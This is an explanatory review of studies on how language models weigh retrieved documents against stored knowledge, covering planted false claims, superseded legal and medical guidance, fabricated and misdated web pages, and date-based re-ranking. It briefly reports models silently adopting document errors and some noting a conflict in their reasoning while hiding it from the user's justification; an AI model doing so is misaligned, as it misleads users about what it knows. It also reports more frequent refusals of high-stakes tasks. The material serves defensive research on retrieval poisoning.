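Longpre and colleagues report that when they replaced the answer in a passage with a different entity, a T5 model fine-tuned on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one fine-tuned on the news questions in NewsQA did so up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, so many of its responses matched neither answer. Some of these were artifacts of strict marking, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. In a sample of 40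 answers that matched neither the passage nor the original, 47.5% were invented.

The researchers had also trained these models for the task, rather than prompting a chatbot. That training explains much of why the models kept their original answers. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions the model had trained on, but 1.5% on test questions whose answers never appeared in training. Models trained on poorer search results kept their original answers more often, presumably because those passages often lacked the answer. The ratio on familiar answers also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

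Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage, so they treated this as a fault to remove. Adding passages with substituted answers to the training data reduced the memorization ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *ClashEval* would count following the passage as a failure whenever the passage was wrong. Memorized answers can persist even when a model reads many passages at once. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a memorization ratio of 2–15% remained after researchers had altered all the evidence.

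The 96% figure can be traced more clearly, to a PopQA test in which Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages that contradicted its stored answer and supported the same alternative. ChatGPT kept its stored answer 3.7% of the time. The eight models they tested followed such passages in about 84–98% of cases on PopQA. On StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, the rate ranged from 55% for Vicuna-7B to 97% for ChatGPT.

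These aren't pure override rates, because Xie and colleagues included questions that the models had answered wrongly. On PopQA, ChatGPT's closed-book answers were right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4%. When it was wrong, the passage supported the true answer, so ChatGPT was often right to follow it. But its override rate must still have been very high. If half of its stored answers were right, then even if every answer it kept was one of those, it would have given up 92.6% of its right answers.

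Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a conflicting passage. They attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, violations of common sense or questions that hinted at the answer. One passage argued that snow is black, and another that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in method. One study gave crude substitutions to readers specially trained on questions, while the other gave fluent passages to prompted chatbots. Passage quality alone explains part of the gap, since the chatbots in Xie and colleagues' study also resisted crude substitutions.

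### How much depends on wording

If a model had a fixed tendency to trust documents, rephrasing the question should make little difference. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested this on 31 openly available models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, by repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. The prompt states, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland.

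Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned in training when the prompt ended in a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended in an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, while its body gives 95. An appendix suggests that the smaller figure is for Pythia, an older family of models, and the larger one is for all 31 models.

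The effects of other changes varied between models. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 100 words on plant cells between the false claim and the question, the rate of following the claim rose from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but fell by 38.8 points in one Ministral model. Further training after the initial training on text made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory on average, and the Ministral models tuned to follow instructions rely on it more. But replacing the bare claim with a fluent passage supporting it increased deference in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points, which agrees with what Xie and colleagues found.

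Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's words in a chatbot. The phrase "Of course" also makes a model more likely to continue with common knowledge, so the swings may well be smaller in a commercial chatbot. But the result makes it hard to treat any rate measured with a single prompt as a property of the model.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models, including open models and newer commercial ones, in 9,970 calls. The questions came from PopQA and covered both famous and obscure subjects, and each false claim was a single confident sentence. In the simplest condition, the false claim came just before the question, with no instruction about which source to use. In another, the model answered the question first, then received a message with the false claim, presented as coming from a new source that disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller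 experiment on 100 questions, telling the model to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false claim.

| Model | Claim alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
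| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The models didn't know all the answers, so these aren't pure override rates either. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right without a document. Even if every false claim it rejected was about something it knew, it still gave up more than 97% of its right answers in the simplest condition. That is far above GPT-4o's 60.8% on *ClashEval*, but the gap doesn't show that newer models are more easily misled, because most of the false answers here were names of the right type, while *ClashEval* also included absurd ones such as "Simpsonsopolis".

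Most models followed the false claim less often when they had already given an answer, especially on famous subjects. Claude followed it on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the most famous ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the structure of the conversation and describes it as genuine competition between the stored answer and the document. However, the second message also announced a disagreement, which the simplest condition did not, and this warning may explain part of the change. Telling the models their earlier answers within a single message had much less effect on the three closed commercial models. GPT-5.5 still followed the claim 98.2% of the time, and did so at the same rate on questions it had answered correctly on its own.

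DeepSeek, oddly, followed the false claim less often after giving its own answer than when told outright to rely on its own knowledge. This is partly because it hedged or gave a third answer 25.5% of the time in the conversation.

### Obedience or belief?

A few of the false claims in this test were absurd. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived nearly 4,000 years ago, as the father of US senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963, as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. Claude rejected only four of the 450 claims in the simplest condition, so it probably repeated some of the absurd ones, though it is unlikely to have believed them.

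The main objection to treating override rates as a measure of gullibility is that a model may give a wrong answer because the task seems to call for it, even though its stored knowledge is intact. A pupil taking a reading test answers from the passage, even if the passage is wrong, because that is the task. Similarly, the standard *ClashEval* prompt tells the model to use the retrieved text to answer, and a user who states a fact immediately before asking about it seems to want that fact repeated.

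The last column of the table supports this for the commercial models. With the false sentence still in the prompt, a different instruction cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed it from about 98% to 6%. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time, though it hadn't erased what they knew. Wu and colleagues saw a milder effect when they asked GPT-4 to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew of the subject. It followed the documents less often, and its own confidence made more difference.

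But the prompt's instructions don't explain everything. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only false passages, it kept just 3.7% of its stored answers, even though the prompt asked for an answer based on the information given "and your knowledge".

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Task Matters*, where they held the conflict fixed and changed the task. For example, if a model answers that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible rival passage attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one describes a dance party. The researchers first checked that the model gave the same answer under several phrasings, then gave it one of the passages and four options to choose from.

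When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. A model that followed the instruction would have stayed close to 89%. GPT-5.2 also failed to follow the opposite instruction, to use only the passage, and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its own view. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern. The conflict made hardly any difference when the task was only to copy out a sentence.

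The 33.7% figure shows that a plausible passage can sway a model told to ignore it, but not how often the model ends up with a false belief. Sun and colleagues took their questions from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, and they scored the model on whether it repeated its earlier answer. Changing its answer about the grooves on Phobos after reading a good case for gravity might be reasonable if the model hadn't been told to ignore the passage.

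By contrast, GPT-5.5 followed the false claim only 6% of the time under a similar instruction. The difference could come from the models, the explicit warning about errors, or the material, since a full passage on a disputed question is harder to dismiss than one sentence about a film director. No study has tested these explanations separately, so developers can't assume that an instruction that works on simple false claims will also work on a well-argued page.

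Another way to distinguish obedience from belief is to check whether the model mentions the disagreement, since a person who answers from a passage they know is wrong will often say so. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. It kept only the 86 questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Another model then wrote documents defending a wrong answer, and the five had to choose an option and justify it in a few sentences.

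Most answers adopted the document's error. The researchers ran the same test on two older collections of false documents, and the models resisted the error more than half the time only on FaithEval, whose claims openly contradict the facts. About a third of all responses mentioned a conflict, and these were much more likely to be right. The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without any sign of noticing a problem. This is what one would expect if the model had failed to compare the document with what it knew.

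There were also signs that some models knowingly obeyed the document. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes pointed out the conflict in the justification and still gave the document's answer. Neither the reasoning nor the justification fully records what happens inside a model, so a model that didn't mention a conflict wasn't necessarily deceived. Claude mentioned conflicts far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have underestimated how often it noticed them.

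A model can carry out a task based on a false document and still tell the user about the error. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and had the highest rate of correcting the error while doing it. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. Correcting the error or refusing the task serves the user better than following the document without mentioning the error.

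*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces deference, using false messages from other AI agents instead of documents. When the errors were planted, reasoning cut the override rate from 45% to 9% in a DeepSeek model and from 15% to 1% in Kimi. This suggests that the models were not only obeying the message but also failing to check it, and that they could catch the error when they did check. When the errors were ones other agents had made naturally, reasoning changed the rate by no more than two percentage points in three of the four models and raised it from 15% to 32% in GPT-5.4. Natural errors were harder to catch, perhaps because they often come with the reasoning that produced them, whereas a planted error doesn't follow from anything.

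A stricter test would measure what the model does next. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated belief from its behavior, which it measures by the action the model chooses when it can use software tools. Suppose an assistant reads a page with the wrong closing time for a library. It might report that time when asked about the page but plan a visit around the right one, in which case it was only answering the question as worded. That explanation is much less convincing if the assistant also plans the visit around the wrong time.

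The distinction matters little to someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose, because the answer is wrong either way and usually comes without a warning. It matters more to a developer, because a better instruction would solve the problem if the model were only following the document. Better instructions nearly do solve it for short false claims in the best commercial models, but telling a model to rely on its own knowledge also makes it reject documents that would correct its mistakes.

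## What happens when the document used to be correct?

In most of these tests, a researcher had planted the error, but many wrong pages on the web are just old. Until 1 January 2025, a German tenant who wanted to object to a notice of termination had to send the landlord a letter signed by hand. Since then, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this change to test how language models handle amendments to German law. Suppose a tenants' association published a guide in 2020 that told readers to send a signed letter. The guide was right for more than four years and is now a superseded document.

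A model has little reason to reject a guide that used to be correct. A fabricated passage often contains leftover details that contradict the false claim, but the guide is consistent because all of it was once true. Its outdated rule is also more plausible than a tenfold overdose. If the publisher is reputable, checking who published the guide would only make the model more likely to accept it.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outdated advice is harder to detect when it comes with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. Medical guidelines come with supporting evidence, and their recommendations can change from one year to the next. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. Its 2025 guideline dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its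 American approval for urothelial cancer.

Outdated documents also tend to contain the same error. Guides from before the reform all give the same old rule, and the model's training data probably contains similar guides.

The publisher's general reputation gives the wrong value for r, the source's reliability. If nobody updates the guide, it will contain the signed-letter rule whether or not the law has changed, so its text is no evidence that the rule is still in force. The model has to fall back on how often such rules change. If a source was right with probability r₀ when it was published, and a share λ of rules changes each year, then after n years its reliability is about

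$$r = r_0(1-\lambda)^n$$

With r₀ = 0.98 and λ = 0.05, r falls to 0.76 after five years. When there are two possible answers, a model that is 80% confident in its own answer should follow the guide on the day it is published but keep its own answer five years later.

### Publication date and validity interval

The publication date gives only this rough estimate because it doesn't determine either end of the rule's validity interval. If a rule takes effect at time s and lapses at time e, a document that states it gives the right answer to a question about time t only if s ≤ t < e. For the signed-letter rule, e is 1 January 2025. A guide from 2010 and one from December 2024 both became outdated on that day, and an article from autumn 2024 about the coming reform would describe a rule that was not yet in force.

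Each claim needs its own validity interval, because the rest of the 2020 guide may still be correct. *NuggetIndex* (2026) illustrates this with a 2018 document that states a fact that remains true until 2022, and a 2023 document that discusses events of 2020. Database designers have long distinguished between when a fact is true and when it was recorded. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) applies their terms to law, using "valid time" for when a norm has legal effect and "transaction time" for when the official system recorded it.

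The time t is not always today. A lawyer handling a dispute over an email that a tenant sent in December 2024 needs the old rule, and the current statute would mislead them. Such cases are common. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited law that has changed since. In one case decided in 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister's death. The court refused because the law did not name siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, and after reading the current text, a model wrongly awarded her the money.

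Thirteen open models scored an average of 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale when they read the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the relevant time. The average loss was 0.45 points where the rule had changed, and there was no loss where only the wording had changed. These averages are small, but the outcome for a claimant like the sister depends on which version is used.

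The same problem arises in medicine. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) notes that courts judge a doctor's alleged negligence by the medical knowledge of the time, so a system that used only the newest sources would judge the doctor by knowledge that nobody had yet. Dates alone don't always determine which law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) lists exceptions in which a new provision governs earlier events, such as when it fills a gap in the old law.

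### One outdated statement

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often superseded documents cause overrides. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Examples include the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies and the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers for some heart attack patients. Each reversal has a question, a current answer and a superseded answer.

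The researchers asked each question without a document, kept the questions that were answered correctly, and asked those again with a document supporting the superseded answer. They counted an override whenever the second answer was no longer clearly the current one. Each document was a single line giving a year and a recommendation. A full guideline might persuade a model more, or it might contain more clues to its age.

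The table shows the share of correct medical answers that two small open models lost. The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

| How the outdated statement appeared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year only | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Labelled "most current" | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| With its year and the instruction to follow it | 66.0% | 74.5% |
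| With both the label and the instruction | 66.0% | 76.5% |

The top row is the best measure of misplaced trust, because that prompt didn't instruct the model to believe the statement. Adding the instruction roughly doubled the losses, though part of the increase may be due to the models simply following it. The false label "most current" had a large effect on Qwen but little on Llama. Outside medicine, the rates without an instruction were 15–17% for Llama and 29–44% for Qwen.

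With the instruction, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their right answers, depending on the model and which of the four subjects it was tested on. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine. In both model families, the larger version lost more of its right answers than the smaller one in medicine but fewer in software, so larger models were not consistently more resistant.

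When six open models received the up-to-date medical statement instead, they corrected 97–100% of their wrong answers and kept all their right ones. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models can use documents but can't tell which ones still apply. The gap between these figures and the override rates shows that the models were somewhat selective. However, the test of current statements also included the instruction to follow the document, and a model that simply followed that instruction would have accepted them all. The study reports no matching figure for current statements without the instruction.

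GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly on its own, but it lost 74 of its 83 right medical answers (89%) when given a superseded statement. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt produced this figure, but it was probably the instruction to follow the document, since they report the figure among the results for that instruction. GPT-5.5 lost far fewer right answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15).

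The small models used statements even when they had expressed doubt about them. In separate prompts, Ahmed and colleagues gave each statement's date and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen called 76 of the 87 outdated medical statements uncertain. When told to follow statements it had called uncertain, it lost 36 of 49 right answers. Llama called all 87 outdated statements superseded, but it also called 39 of the 87 current statements superseded, so its labels were of little use.

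### The same statement on two dates

An outdated document and a current one differ in content as well as validity, so comparing a model's answers with each can't show whether it is taking the date into account. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals with a known end date and changed only the date the model was supposed to treat as today, keeping the old statement, the question and the answer options the same. For the tenancy rule, this would mean showing the 2020 guide and asking whether an email is enough, first with the date set to December 2024 and then to February 2025.

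The score was the share of old answers before the end date minus the share after it. A model that always switched at the right moment would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0. In two further versions, the prompt included the date when the old recommendation stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
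|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models changed their answers on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. With the end date, Qwen changed its answer on all 50 and Llama on 47 or 50, depending on the format. Interventions on the large models' internal states confirmed that the date drove their answers.

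The results differ sharply, but so do the tasks. When a document states an end date, the model only has to compare two dates, whereas with just a publication date it must also know when the recommendation lapsed. It can't infer from a 2020 guide that the law changed in 2025. The test used all 50 reversals for every model, whether or not the model knew of the change, so some of the low scores probably reflect missing knowledge. Either way, adding a publication date to a document won't protect these models from it, but adding an end date protects the larger ones.

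### When the current page is there too

A search often returns the new rule along with the old one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, an early large benchmark for this situation. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, extracted the facts that had changed, and generated 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. In their prompts, they gave the model the current date and the date each passage was last modified, and told it to favour the most current information.

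An outdated passage did much more harm than one that was on topic but lacked the answer. Given the current passage and two that lacked the answer, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, accuracy fell to 81.1%, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4.3% to 14.1%. Accuracy for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 89.4% to 66.9%.

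The order of the passages also affected accuracy. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B got 90.1% right when the newer one came first and 75.1% when it came second. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the newer one came second, getting 70.0% right, compared with 42.1% when it came first. A model that relied only on the dates would have scored the same in either order, so both were partly responding to position.

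In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled version of this comparison on facts that an AI agent might keep in its memory. Each prompt held four numbered statements and the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated to the current fact, but only 44.6% when one of them was an obsolete version of it. The newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. Whenever either model was wrong, it gave the obsolete value.

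Age may not be the cause, though. The updates were fictional, and many of the obsolete statements were true in the real world. One update changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, to Thomas Kyd. A model that answered Beaumarchais may have been using its stored knowledge. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names.

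### Live search

Models that run their own searches have the same difficulty with fast-changing facts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced TREK, a set of tests based on 144 questions about such facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. These results depend on the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than its score without search.

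To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers checked whether the search results contained the needed evidence. They then reran each failed question twice, once with only the right pages and once with those pages mixed into the other results. A model that still failed when given only the right pages had misread them, and one that failed only when the other results were included had been distracted.

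In 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's, the model failed at least one of these reruns even though it had the needed evidence. Flawed queries or missing evidence contributed to only 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's. A failure can have both kinds of cause. The percentages and significance tests imply small samples, 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, but the difference is large enough to suggest that fetching better pages would fix only a minority of the errors.

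Hu and colleagues also found that some answers in their own answer key were wrong, usually because the facts had changed since the answers were written.

### Which pages mislead?

Live results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a version with fixed pages. They argue that in older benchmarks such as HoH and LongSeal, another collection of dated pages, nearly all the misleading pages are older than the right one. A program could therefore score well by always choosing the newest page, without understanding any of them. The models tested on HoH did badly even though the prompt recommended this shortcut, but a newer model that had learned it would seem to have solved the problem.

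TREK closes the loophole by including other kinds of misleading pages. One of its questions is who has won the Album of the Year award the most times. An outdated page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins each, which was true until February 2024. A near-miss page from 2026 correctly names Taylor Swift as the performing artist with the most wins, which answers a narrower question. A republished page repeats the old tie under a new date. A fabricated page credits someone else with six wins.

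The table shows accuracy as the mixture changes. The right pages are always present, along with up to 20 misleading ones.

| Misleading pages | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and near-miss | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

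Old pages with accurate dates lowered these models' scores by only 6 to 7 points. Near-miss pages lowered them by another 2 to 9 points, and republished and fabricated pages lowered them the most. Those last two kinds always appeared together, so the effect of a false date can't be separated from the effect of a false claim. Both also had obviously suspicious addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", and hiding the addresses lowered scores by another 6 to 9 points. Real deceptive sites are less obvious, so the bottom row may be more realistic.

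When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. They take this as evidence that models rely heavily on timestamps, but a model that always chose the newest page would have failed almost every question. Swapping the web addresses of correct and deceptive pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, so on this test the address mattered more than the date.

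Outdated pages had a small effect in TREK, whereas GPT-5.5 lost 89% of its right medical answers in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because the model could compare documents only in TREK. TREK always included the right page, usually with a later date. Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the outdated statement, so the newest document available was wrong. A tenant's chatbot that finds only the 2020 guide also has no newer document to compare it with.

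### The limits of preferring recent pages

A search system can try to remove old pages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, on collections with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It scored a document d for a question q as

$$s(d,q) = 0.5\cos(d,q) + 0.5\,y(d) + 0.1\,I(d)$$

Here cos(d, q) measures how closely the document matches the question, y(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the document explicitly mentions replacing earlier advice. When the documents had correct dates, the re-ranker cut the share of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. But 53–61% of answers were still wrong, apparently including answers to questions the models would have missed anyway.

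The scaling of the dates may explain the small gain. If an index spans 40 years, a document that is one year newer gains only 0.0125, and a slight difference in wording can outweigh that. In an easier trial, where the dates were correct and a simple rule preferred the newer document, both GPT-4o and Claude stopped giving outdated answers.

The re-ranker's benefit depends on those dates being present and correct. Without dates, its effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of about 1 point. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document, so it did worse than ranking by relevance alone. Website owners have a reason to supply wrong dates, since search engines often rank recent pages higher. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that fixing a typo can be enough to reset a page's "last updated" date.

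Language models that rank search results also favour text that looks recent. Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them again. All seven moved the "newer" passages up, in one case by 95 places. When two passages were equally relevant, dating the one a model had preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025 reversed its choice up to 25% of the time on average. Passages in the main test moved only two to five places out of 100 on average, but any movement was an error because the dates carried no information.

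Accurate dates can also mislead, because an old page may still be correct. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of the relevant document appearing also fell, from 87% to 70%. Favouring recent pages is wrong in principle for questions about the past. Prior and colleagues found that web search improved models' answers about German law unevenly and drew models toward newer provisions even when an older one governed the case. Retrieving only the version of the law in force on the date of the events improved results on every type of question.

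That filter works because someone recorded when each version of the statute was in force. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a more general fact store, which records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid, and what replaced it. A normal search returns only facts that are still valid, but the store keeps the old ones for questions about the past. It would return the email rule to a tenant asking today and could return the signed-letter rule to a lawyer asking about 2024.

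Most of the web has no such records. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which extracts validity dates from ordinary text, reports that most collections rarely state them. It treats a fact with no stated period as valid at all times. The 2020 tenancy guide could not have included an end date, because its authors didn't know the law would change. The date has to come from a later document, such as the amending act. *post-graph-rag* relies mainly on succession. Its operators list relations that can't both hold, such as friend and enemy, and when a later document asserts one of them, the program stops treating the other as current. This works only if the later document is in the collection and the program can match both documents to the same rule.

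## When do models reject a correct update?

The German tenancy reform can also illustrate the opposite error, where a model rejects a correct update. Suppose a chatbot's training data predates 2025, so without search it would still answer that a tenant must send a signed letter. If its search finds the amending act, it should change its answer to email. Most models probably would, because when a model sees a single document, it rejects a correct update much less often than it lets a wrong document override a correct answer. On *ClashEval*, six models failed to adopt 10–21% of the corrections in accurate documents but gave up 42–79% of their correct answers when shown wrong ones.

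Both rates partly reflect how strongly a model tends to follow documents. A model with a strong tendency accepts most corrections along with most errors, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that it can tell them apart. Models are also likely to have lower confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and they follow documents more readily when their confidence is lower.

### When the passage mentions the wrong answer

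Models reject real documents outright even less often. When Kortukov and colleagues gave models genuine passages that corrected their wrong answers, the models repeated the wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They concluded that models do not ignore retrieved documents often enough to cause a significant problem in practice. Augenstein likewise reports that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read.

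But a model that drops its wrong answer doesn't always give the right one. Averaged over six datasets, Mixtral-8x7B kept its wrong answer 2.2% of the time, gave the right one 77.4% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 20.6% of the time. The formula for prior bias counts every wrong answer, so by that measure the model failed on about 23% of the corrections. Many of these failures are probably misreadings, which need a different fix from a tendency to keep the wrong answer.

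In the few cases where models rejected the update outright, the passage was more likely to mention the stored answer. In one example, the model was asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Its stored answer was Beyoncé, and it repeated that answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. In Llama2-7B's refusals, the stored answer appeared somewhere in the passage 32–88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5–28% across all the conflicts.

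To test whether the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to passages, under the label "Unrelated text". On one dataset, SQuAD, this raised Llama2-7B's refusals to update from 0.4% to 12.0% and cut its right answers by 13 points. Some of this may be ordinary distraction, since any plausible name gives a model something else to copy. Blanking out the wrong answer where it already appeared reduced refusals, but in most cases it also slightly reduced the share of right answers. The models had switched to other wrong answers, so the mention wasn't their only difficulty.

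The effect could matter more for updates than these small percentages suggest. A page announcing a change often names what it replaces, as when an amending act quotes the old rule or a report on a new minister mentions the predecessor. Kortukov and colleagues also suspect that the bias is a larger problem where knowledge changes and documents are more complex.

### Evidence on both sides

Models commonly reject an update once they also have a passage that supports their stored answer. Xie and colleagues gave models different mixtures of passages for and against the models' stored answers. The table shows how often three models kept the stored answer on PopQA, counting only responses that matched either the stored answer or the opposing one.

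| Passages agreeing with the model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of two | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| One of three | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One of two | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two of four | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| Two of three | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

When two passages contradicted GPT-4's answer and one supported it, GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that is only partly fair. Under the odds rule, two equally reliable passages that disagree cancel out, so GPT-4 should have kept its answer every time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. It did so only 65.4% of the time. About half of GPT-4's closed-book answers on PopQA were also right, so keeping them was often correct.

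There are two better reasons to suspect a bias. If the passages are equally reliable, going from one for and one against the model's answer to two for and two against shouldn't change how often the model keeps that answer, yet it raised the rate by 20 points for ChatGPT and 10 for GPT-4. And in the one-against-one case, the agreeing passage was background that the model itself had written when first asked. It contained no new evidence, so it should have carried no weight. The same problem can arise when a search engine returns a page containing an error that the model learned in training.

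The bias was stronger for well-known subjects, and GPT-4 kept about 80% of its answers on the most popular ones. For some models, the order of the passages mattered even more, although order is not evidence. Given one passage that supported its answer and one that contradicted it, Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's rate hardly changed with the order.

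### Are changing facts harder to update?

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that models are harder to sway on questions that had several answers in their training data, even though this leaves them without one firm answer. They classed a fact as changing if editors had altered its entry in Wikidata, a public database, more than once, and took disputed facts from edits that Wikipedia's editors kept reversing. They then gave three models of about 7 billion weights a Wikipedia passage for each question, either in its original form or with a different answer.

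Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for static facts, but in only 61.0% for changing facts and 63.8% for disputed ones. It repeated its own answer in 6.2% of cases for static facts and 9.4% for each of the other two types. The other two models showed the same pattern. The number of edits predicted resistance better than popularity did, while the semantic entropy of a model's sampled answers had almost no correlation with it. Marjanović and colleagues worry that retrieval will work worst on the facts that most need it. But half of the passages for static and changing facts were false, so their figures measure how often models follow a passage, whether it is right or wrong.

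The same year, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues reported in *MuLan* that facts that change over time were easier to update. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced the results of both *MuLan* and *DYNAMICQA*, then ran each study's method on the other's questions. On the *MuLan* questions, changing facts were easier to update with either method. The *DYNAMICQA* questions gave mixed results.

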